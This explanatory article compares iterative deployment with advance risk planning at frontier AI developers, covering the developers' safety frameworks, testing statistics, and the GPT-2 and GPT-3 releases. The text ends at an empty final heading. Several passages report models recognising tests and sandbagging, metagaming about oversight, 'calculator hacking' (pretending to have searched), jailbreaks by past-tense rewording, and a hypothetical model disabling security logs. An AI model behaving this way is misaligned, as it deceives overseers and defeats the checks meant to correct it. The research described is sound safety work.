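# Iterative deployment and speculative risk planning at frontier AI developers

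## Two ways to find out whether a model is safe to release

Iterative deployment and speculative risk planning are two methods that AI companies use to find out whether a new model is dangerous. Iterative deployment means releasing models in successive steps and using what the company sees in real use to correct the model, its safeguards and the next release. Speculative risk planning means working out what a model might do or help somebody to do, and settling tests and safeguards, before there is evidence of harm. "Speculative" here means ahead of the evidence and doesn't imply that the harm is fanciful, though the industry sometimes uses the word more loosely. xAI (2026), the maker of the Grok models, writes in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* that exact scenarios of humans losing control of an AI system "are speculative and difficult to precisely specify", yet it tests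 its models for deceptiveness and other traits that could contribute to them.

The question is most pressing for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI. Their models can hold a conversation, write software and, given the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

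All five companies publish a framework for handling severe risks. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish one. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice are expected to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covers both texts alongside the policies of twelve developers in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

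### From training to general release

A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text and code, then shapes its behaviour through further rounds of practice and feedback. Starting a training run is already a safety decision, because thieves can steal a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) even if the developer never sells access to it. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards during development for models at "Critical", its highest capability level, whether or not it plans to release them, according to the policy text that METR reproduces. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they begin training or internal deployment.

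Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. Staff may let it write code, run experiments or help build its successor. The developer has to decide what the model may access and who monitors it, and companies' rules on this differ considerably. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a review before high-risk internal use of a model that has reached a level at which it might undermine human control or greatly speed up AI research, but safeguards against misuse by outsiders need not pass review before internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to internal use only "in some cases", where the concern is a model that evades oversight. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's separate review before internal deployment and its monitoring of how staff use its models.

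In a limited release, the developer gives access only to outside users it selects and decides how much testing to do first. Google DeepMind may skip its full capability assessment for a small group of trusted testers if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also includes a "controlled deployment", which gives a capped percentage of a product's users access to a model. Meta makes a preliminary assessment beforehand if the model is likely to be more capable in an area of catastrophic risk than those it has already deployed.

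General release makes the model available to the public or to any paying customer. The decision to release depends on residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If something goes wrong, the developer can usually perform a rollback, which means withdrawing the model or update and restoring the earlier version. A developer that publishes the model's weights loses this option because it cannot recall copies from other people's machines.

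### Planning ahead of the evidence

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron, which is unusually good at writing software. The company's planners begin with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a model could contribute to a particular harm. In theirs, a small criminal gang with no expert hackers uses Heron to break into a firm's network, move from machine to machine, copy the files and demand a ransom. The planners ask which of these steps such gangs now lack the skill to complete, because a model that helps only with the easy steps adds little risk.

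Meta includes an outcome in its framework only if it is plausible, catastrophic, unachievable without general-purpose AI, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario and that there may always be "unknown unknowns".

The planners then set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers safeguards they chose in advance. Developers mostly define thresholds in words. For instance, the middle of OpenAI's three tiers for cyberattacks begins where a model gives small organisations substantial help by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Somebody has to turn such descriptions into test scores, and Meta's framework shows one way to do it. Testers give the model simple hacking puzzles in several categories and allow it ten independent attempts at each puzzle. If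 it solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in each category, Meta concludes that the model does not exceed its "moderate or lower" level of risk. A model can reach 75% even if it fails most of its attempts. If all puzzles were equally hard, a model with a chance *p* of success on each attempt would solve a puzzle within ten attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 75% when *p* is only about 13%.

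If Heron scored 80% in one category, it would provisionally count as "high" risk under Meta's rule, and the company would have to run harder tests before releasing it. One of these tests uses a simulated corporate network with standard defences. If Heron got through the network from end to end without setting off an alarm, the "high" rating would stand.

Such tests are pre-deployment evaluations, in which the developer measures a model's abilities or behaviour before putting it to a given use. In red teaming, experts try to make the model fail or trick it into helping with something it should refuse. Testers may not draw out everything a model can do, so OpenAI treats a single round of measurement as a lower bound on ability. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic lists among the limitations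 of its own risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Heron's makers next train it to refuse requests for help with intrusions, add a classifier (a separate program that scans requests and answers for signs of an attack) and check the identity of customers who want its full abilities. The red team then attacks the model with these safeguards in place. If a model has reached one of Google DeepMind's critical levels, the staff must also write a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use).

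Developers often have to decide whether to release a model on inconclusive evidence. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Under that rule, Heron's developers would apply the stronger safeguards after an ambiguous result. They might give vetted security firms access to the full model and offer the public a restricted version, or they might not release it at all.

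### Learning from release

With iterative deployment, the developer starts from the same trained model but needs less certainty at the outset. Heron's makers release it to 200 companies and watch for trouble using much the same methods that developers describe in their frameworks: automated detection, human review of flagged conversations and reports from users. xAI may also look for patterns of misuse in public forums, software repositories and known malware.

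In the third week, a customer complains that Heron switched off a server's security logs. The customer had asked Heron to speed up the server's nightly maintenance, and Heron switched off the logs because they slowed the job down. The engineers search their records and find 30 similar cases in 300,000 sessions, or one in 10,000. No threat model had included this behavior. The 2,000 sessions that the company ran before release had only about an 18% chance of containing at least one such case.

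The company can now correct the model in place or roll it back, depending on how bad the harm is and how long a repair will take. Heron's makers restore the earlier version for server work, retrain the new one, and add a log-tampering test to the set that every later model must pass. They widen access only after a second small release has gone without problems. Google DeepMind similarly lets incidents and monitoring change a safety case, and it sends any material change back for review.

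Iterative deployment depends on somebody noticing the fault and on the damage being small enough to undo. Switched-off logs meet both conditions in most firms, but an attack by the ransom gang does not. If the gang had been among the first 200 customers, the monitoring team might have learned of the weakness from a hospital that had lost its patient records.

### The dispute between them

No large developer relies on only one method. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison set capability thresholds, and the policies typically call for evaluation before and after deployment. OpenAI, the company most closely associated with iterative deployment, also has tiers, threat models and a rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. Anthropic, which published the first threshold policy in 2023, also runs a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders to find ways round its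 models' safeguards, as described in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

People dispute how much evidence must exist before each step, and who bears the harm from a mistake. If a developer releases a model too early, the harm falls on its users and on strangers who never agreed to take part. A developer that waits too long loses income and falls behind its rivals, and people the model would have helped go without it.

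The main reason for learning from use is that, as xAI points out, nobody can list in advance what millions of people will do with a general-purpose tool. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand for many manipulation risks, such as influence operations. It has also long argued that AI advances continuously, so each release prepares developers and the public for the next.

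The case for planning is strongest when there is no second attempt. A developer cannot learn how to prevent an engineered epidemic by waiting for one, and if safeguards take months to build, work on them must start before the danger is evident. The drawback is that planners will sometimes hold back a harmless model and may never find out that it was harmless.

Critics add that release dates distort both methods, because a fixed launch date shortens the tests beforehand and withdrawing a model becomes expensive once customers depend on it. Developers acknowledge this pressure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause if safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic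 now declines to bind itself alone to the measures it recommends for the whole industry.

Rivals also affect the risk calculation directly, because developers consider marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what other models and tools already make possible. Google DeepMind may judge a release less dangerous if an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for any one release, but if every developer reasons this way, a single careless launch lowers the safety standard for all of them.

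Developers sometimes slow down despite competitive pressure. Late in 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, a substantial delay by Amodei's account, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Both methods depend on that willingness, because a failed evaluation or an alarming report from a customer is useless if the company will not act on it.

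### What the developers say they do

The frameworks record what companies intend, and the companies decide whether they have met their own conditions. One outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new version's tighter security standard but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. OpenAI has two frameworks in force, the Preparedness Framework and the newer Frontier Governance Framework, which applies the relevant parts of the first to the company's legal duties. When it published the newer one, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it handles the most serious risks.

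| Developer and framework | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Builds threat models and tests models against tiers of risk; does not deploy if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Monitors with classifiers, human review and investigations; prefers monitoring to prior tests for many manipulation risks |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Matches capability thresholds to planned safeguards; explains in Risk Reports whether it believes the benefits justify the risks | Keeps testing its safeguards through red teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence; publishes changes in Risk Reports |
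| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds; requires a safety case once a model reaches a critical level | Monitors use and incidents; may revise safeguards and safety cases in response |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Rates the model before adding safeguards; releases a high-risk model only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower | Monitors whether safeguards still work; updates its published report if a major incident alters the risk assessment |
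| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (June 2026) | Makes risk evaluations a precondition of public release; may reserve full functions for trusted parties | Gathers user feedback and incident reports; may revoke accounts or temporarily shut a system down |

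## What tests before release and use after release can each show

Testing a model before release samples far less of its behaviour than watching it in use afterwards. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a test set typically holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in testing can therefore happen daily after release.

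### How much a clean test result rules out

Suppose testers run *n* conversations, each with the same unknown chance *p* of a serious failure, and see no failures. The chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high *p* would make it very unlikely, so testers conventionally rule out any value of *p* that would produce it less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining value, the 95% upper bound, is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

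If testers see no failures in 10,000 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. At that rate, a billion conversations would include 300,000 failures, but the true number might be zero, and the testers have no way to tell.

If a failure actually occurs once in a million conversations, the 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of containing at least one case. Testers would need three million conversations without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. A trial release of ten million conversations should contain about ten cases, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing none.

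Users and monitors still have to notice failures that occur after release. If there are ten failures in ten million conversations, and users and monitors catch only one case in ten, they should expect to find one, and they have a better than one-in-three chance of finding none. An automated classifier that raises a false alarm on one in a thousand harmless conversations would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations alongside the ten real failures, and the company's reviewers would have to sort through them all. Some harms also go unreported, because someone who has obtained useful instructions for making a toxin won't complain the way a customer whose server logs vanish will.

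### Why real tests fall short of the formula

The rule of three assumes that each test is independent of the others, but testers often write many versions of the same prompt. If 10,000 prompts are really 100 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, and the model treats every rewording alike, the testers have only 100 observations and the upper bound is 3%. Sometimes, though, rewording greatly changes how the model responds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, cites research in which people got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Testers therefore can't know in advance which variations count as new evidence.

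The formula also holds only if test conversations resemble real ones. Testers usually choose difficult prompts to find failures, so their results are a poor estimate of how common failures are in ordinary use. A model that fails on 5% of the prompts its predecessor failed on might fail in one ordinary conversation in a thousand or one in ten million.

Ordinary conversations can also go wrong in ways that tests miss. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

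A trial release gives a skewed sample of use too. A developer that admits only customers it trusts excludes the people most likely to misuse the model. Criminals may also need months to work out what a new model is good for, so little misuse in the first month is weak evidence about what they will do later.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness undermines calculations based on test results more than any of these problems, because running more tests doesn't help. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, even a million tests without a failure show only how it behaves in tests. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use, and that some models in experiments have performed below their ability during an evaluation, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging.

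In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2 could distinguish evaluations from real use. They showed transcripts of the model's work to a separate copy of it and asked which of the two each came from. The copy labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on the format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file named solution.py.

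A model that can recognize a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks. The researchers therefore also had a monitor read GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In that reasoning, the model mentioned that its alignment was being evaluated in 26.8% of tests for scheming (covertly working against the people in charge), 1.2% of tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score), and 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers also looked for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about the oversight process, and found it in 62% of the scheming tests, 76% of the reward-hacking tests, and 0.12% of real conversations.

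These figures don't establish how much recognising a test improved GPT-5.2's behaviour. They also depend on the model writing down its reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions, in which case a low figure would no longer be reassuring.

### Estimating failure rates without a release

Researchers have tried to learn more from testing by extrapolating from small samples and by making the tests more like real use.

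Jones and colleagues took the first route. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a prompt that it refuses 999 times may produce the unwanted behaviour on the thousandth. They call a prompt's chance of producing that behaviour its elicitation probability. Estimating this probability for each prompt, instead of recording a single pass or fail, lets testers see which prompts produced no unwanted behaviour in the test but had a relatively high chance of doing so.

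The forecast then extends the pattern found among the most dangerous prompts. For example, the most dangerous prompt in a hundred might work once in 10,000 tries, and the most dangerous in a thousand once in 1,000. The probability rises from 10^−4 to 10^−3, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter. The method assumes that the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The most dangerous prompt in 10,000 should then work about once in 180 tries, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about once in 50. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set.

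To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets of the prompts and compared them with results from the rest. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. For the single worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time across all settings, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates give a developer false confidence. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is easy to calculate but is only a proxy for a useful answer.

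Small chances also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, no single prompt looks dangerous, but an attacker who tries each one once will almost certainly succeed.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can still distinguish one failure a year from one an hour. However, the experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, and going from 1,000 tests to a billion conversations requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend that far but lacked the resources to check. They also drew the test prompts and the simulated deployment prompts from the same source, so their results don't show how well the method works when attackers adapt or customers find a new use for the model.

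OpenAI's method addresses the other weakness, artificial prompts. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. Automated graders counted known kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and a separate audit looked for new ones. After the model's release, the researchers ran the same graders on its real conversations to check their forecasts. They did this with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

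The method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between one model and the next. The researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on prohibited content, where the method was right in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts were right in 7. GPT-5.2 also recognised the simulated conversations as tests much less often, labelling 5.12% of them as evaluations, almost the same share as for real conversations.

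The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that they would beat a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. They did not beat it overall, but they did in most categories where the rate had changed substantially. Their largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers could reduce. A retrospective audit showed that the method would have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

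Simulating conversations appeals to a developer because, as OpenAI says in its public summary, coverage grows with computing power instead of with the labour of writing tests. But a million simulated conversations give only about a 10% chance of catching a failure that happens once in ten million, and Williams and colleagues recommend other methods for catastrophes that rare.

Agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, are harder to simulate because their actions change files and systems outside the conversation. OpenAI's researchers used a second model to simulate the results of those actions, giving it the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool use and read-only access to the network. They then used another model to identify which of two runs was real. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with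 11.6% when the simulator lacked those aids. Realistic tests can still miss failures, and OpenAI discovered some in a long-running model only through limited internal use.

Outsiders can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's private data. OpenAI suggests the error may be larger because people who volunteered their chats kept sensitive subjects out of them, and because people's use of AI has changed since then.

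Tests built from real usage are a by-product of iterative deployment, because a company has users' conversations only if it released a previous model. Those conversations are least informative about a new model that can do something its predecessor could not.

### When it pays to release and learn

Whether a developer should release a model or keep testing depends on what it would learn from more testing and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is safe, it brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, it brings no benefit and does damage once. The developer can release it now, or spend the first period on tests that catch 90% of harmful models and never reject a safe one.

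If the damage is 50, releasing now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13. Waiting gives up one period's benefit and leaves a 1% chance of releasing a harmful model by mistake, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 8.5. The developer should release now. If the damage is 500, releasing now is worth −32 and waiting is worth 4. The two choices are equally good when the damage is 100.

A developer can also run a pilot, releasing the model to 5% of customers in the first period and, if nothing goes wrong, to everyone in the second. The table is based on the assumption that a pilot catches 90% of harmful models, the same share as the good tests. It also includes a case with worse tests.

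| Choice for the first period | Value if harm costs 50 | Value if harm costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 13 | −32 |
| Wait, with tests that catch 90% of harmful models | 8.5 | 4 |
| Wait, with tests that catch 50% | 6.5 | −16 |
| Pilot, where harm is in proportion to the number of users | 8.7 | 1.95 |
| Pilot, where one user can cause the whole harm | 4.45 | −40.55 |

A full release is the best option when mistakes do little harm. When they do serious harm, good tests are better than a pilot, but if the tests catch only half of the harmful models, the pilot is the only option with a positive value. This is the best argument for iterative deployment, and it holds only if harm is proportional to the number of users. If a single customer can do all the damage, a pilot is worse than a full release because the developer runs the same risk for less benefit.

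So the harm has to be limited, and it also has to be visible and reversible, as it was when Heron's server logs were switched off. If a pilot ends without anyone noticing the damage, a general release follows directly.

The answer can also depend on whose losses count. Bengio and colleagues note that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent them. Suppose the damage to society would be 500 and the developer would bear a tenth of it. The developer then counts only 50 in its calculation and values the release at 13, while society as a whole stands to lose 32. This can happen even if nobody at the company misjudges the danger. A rival's launch may strengthen the incentive to release now by reducing what the model can earn later.

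### Choices that cannot be undone

Economists have studied such decisions for half a century. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who can develop a piece of wild land now or later. Development is permanent, and the planner will later know more about what the land is worth developed or wild. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a planner who is not averse to risk should be more reluctant to develop now than the expected benefits would suggest, because leaving the land wild keeps both uses possible.

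The same effect appears in the example above if the damage is 150. Releasing the model now is worth 3 and waiting is worth 7.5, but a developer that compares releasing now only with never releasing will go ahead, because releasing now is the better of those two options.

In Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives even while the land is left undeveloped. A developer that keeps its AI model in the laboratory, however, learns only what tests can show and misses what only customers' use would reveal. Much of the disagreement between planners and defenders of early release is about how much can be learned only from use. Better tests, such as those built from real usage, strengthen the case for waiting.

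David Collingridge described the problem from the regulator's side, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't yet foresee why they would need to. By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised favouring decisions that remain easy to correct. Releasing a hosted model with a tested rollback is much easier to correct than publishing its weights.

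Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, many sectors choose when to adopt a technology that raises productivity growth but might be dangerous through misuse, and society learns about the danger over time. They found that adoption should start slowly and speed up as the danger comes to look less likely. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because there is more to lose. Firms that don't bear all the damage they cause will not follow the best path on their own. A single rule for every sector helps but generally doesn't fix this.

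Their results support releasing in stages, but they are about how fast a whole economy adopts a technology, so a company can't infer from them how many customers to admit in the first month.

### The dispute over speculative risks

The calculations above all assume a 10% chance that the model is harmful. If the chance is 1% and the damage is 500, releasing now is worth 14.8 and waiting is worth 9.4, so releasing now becomes the better choice. For the most extreme dangers, nobody knows whether 1% or 10% is closer to the true chance.

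In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should not rely on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. There is neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model for AI catastrophes, so the estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

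Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" more narrowly than most people do, for a risk where the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. Early in 2025, for instance, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. This is the risk that an advanced AI system does enormous harm by acting against its developer's or user's intent.

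Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations hand over responsibility in steps. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system might deceive its overseers until it had enough power to do harm, but they regard this as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine the system's internals. Because risks are hard to establish before deployment, they prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

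The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group reads the essay as advice to give speculative risks low priority, though it concedes that the essay never explicitly recommends this. It first objects that the distinction fails, because forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. On the prediction site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group adds that someone with perfect foresight would give each risk, nuclear war and AI catastrophe, a probability of either 0% or 100%.

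The AI Futures Project's second objection is that the advice would be dangerous even if the distinction held. In early March 2020, some commentators pointed to the exponential spread of the new coronavirus, while others replied that a global pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. The project thinks the second group mistook great uncertainty for evidence of safety, and that people are liable to repeat this mistake. It anticipates the complaint that it picked a convenient example and ignored scares that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. It replies that people should weigh the evidence in each case.

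The first objection weakens the nuclear example, but some uncertainties are still easier to resolve than others. The asteroid example is harder to reconcile with setting speculative risks aside, because astronomers faced with a 2% estimate took more measurements. If research could settle whether a danger is real, it is more valuable to do that research and to delay irreversible steps until the results are in.

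Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this. They call for early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and more research on risks. They mainly object to governments restricting people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject. That objection is much weaker against a company deciding whether to hold back its own product.

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Lazar defends speculation only about futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they already know about AI and society. A developer following this approach would put most of its effort into threat models for the next generation or two of its own systems.

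Governments face the same difficulty with less information, because developers keep much of the evidence private. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Several companies faced a similar choice in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards.

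## From GPT-2 to GPT-4: OpenAI turns from holding back to learning from use

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word across 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and could continue a short prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation of real people online, automated abuse and fakery on social media, and mass-produced spam and phishing messages. With it, OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of the size and withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

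Nobody had misused such a model, so OpenAI based its decision to hold back the full GPT-2 on a threat model and some samples of the model's writing. Its researchers had picked the samples by hand. They estimated that GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar subjects and did worse on technical ones. They knew that other laboratories could rebuild the model, but they hoped to gain time for a debate about what AI researchers should publish. They called the decision an experiment and said it might be wrong.

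Many researchers already thought the decision was wrong. A day later, the machine-learning teacher Jeremy Howard wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) that academics who work on language had responded largely negatively. He said they thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no position on the withholding itself but objected to hints of danger that OpenAI had not backed up. OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered an open letter demanding release by disputing the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

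### Four sizes in nine months

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions, see how people used each one, and meanwhile give selected researchers access to the biggest ones.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No outside use to learn from |
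| May | 355 million | OpenAI judged that many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | Four research partners at work; more than five groups had told OpenAI of replicating GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse; other developers had released larger models |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

The partners studied the harms that OpenAI had feared. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news stories that GPT-2 had written and a person had selected. In one group, 72% found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In a later study without human selection, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase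 as a reason to release the full model. But a developer that compares each version only with the one before can justify every release this way, no matter how large the total increase becomes.

Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and it produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. A University of Texas team studied how well software could detect GPT-2's text, and a University of Oregon team studied biases in the text.

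OpenAI's detector classified about 95% of texts correctly in a test where half were machine-written, but it would be much less useful where machine-written text is rare. If 1% of a million posts were machine-written and the detector were right 95% of the time on both kinds, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people. About five in six flags would be false. OpenAI had said that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

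The model could therefore do much of what OpenAI had feared, but hardly anyone seemed to want to use it that way. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. OpenAI saw people discuss misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, but found no related code or campaigns. The paper attributes much of this interest to press coverage of GPT-2's announcement, and reports that it had faded by the middle of May. OpenAI had little chance of seeing what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, so the findings were reassuring only about amateurs and moderately skilled programmers.

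OpenAI made the last release on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). By then, withholding the model protected very little, because a group at Brown University had already published a similar one, partly to show that it could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing after talking to other researchers. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

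During the nine months, researchers had less access and OpenAI lost some goodwill. The approach also had a weakness as a way to learn from use. Because OpenAI was publishing weights, it could withhold the next model size but couldn't take back any it had already released. A developer can't count on controlling when its weights become public, either. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts, the weights leaked 12 days later.

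### Renting out GPT-3

With GPT-3, OpenAI changed how it released its models. From June 2020 it kept the model on its own servers and let developers send requests through an API, at first in a private trial. OpenAI could now see how customers used the model, limit how much text they generated, and revoke their access.

Almost two years later, the company reported what it had learned in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), whose lead author, Miles Brundage, had also worked on the GPT-2 release. OpenAI had built its rules and detection systems around the dangers that research had led it to expect, above all political disinformation. By 2022 it had blocked hundreds of would-be abusers of GPT-3, whose aims were far more varied than that. Some wanted to write spam for dubious medical products, and others to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not foreseen these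 uses or not expected them to be so common.

OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles. The cap made little difference to how often people broke the rules, which OpenAI learned only by lifting it for a few customers. OpenAI came to think that short posts which amplify misleading content might be the bigger danger.

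This is good evidence that planners overlook common abuses, but weaker evidence that they were wrong to worry about disinformation. Spammers are numerous and careless, while a competent influence operation tries to look like an ordinary customer, so a count of the people OpenAI caught will overrepresent spammers. OpenAI had not published its incident figures, so outsiders could not judge the proportions.

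The company also admitted avoidable mistakes. It first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project and filtered toxic material out of the training data less thoroughly than it might have for a product. It was also slow to act on some misuse because it had no policy covering it. Its commercial experience was encouraging, since customers strongly preferred models trained to follow instructions with a technique OpenAI had developed for safety research. But it warned that safety and commercial interests would not always align, because more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate.

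### Claude stays in the laboratory and ChatGPT goes out

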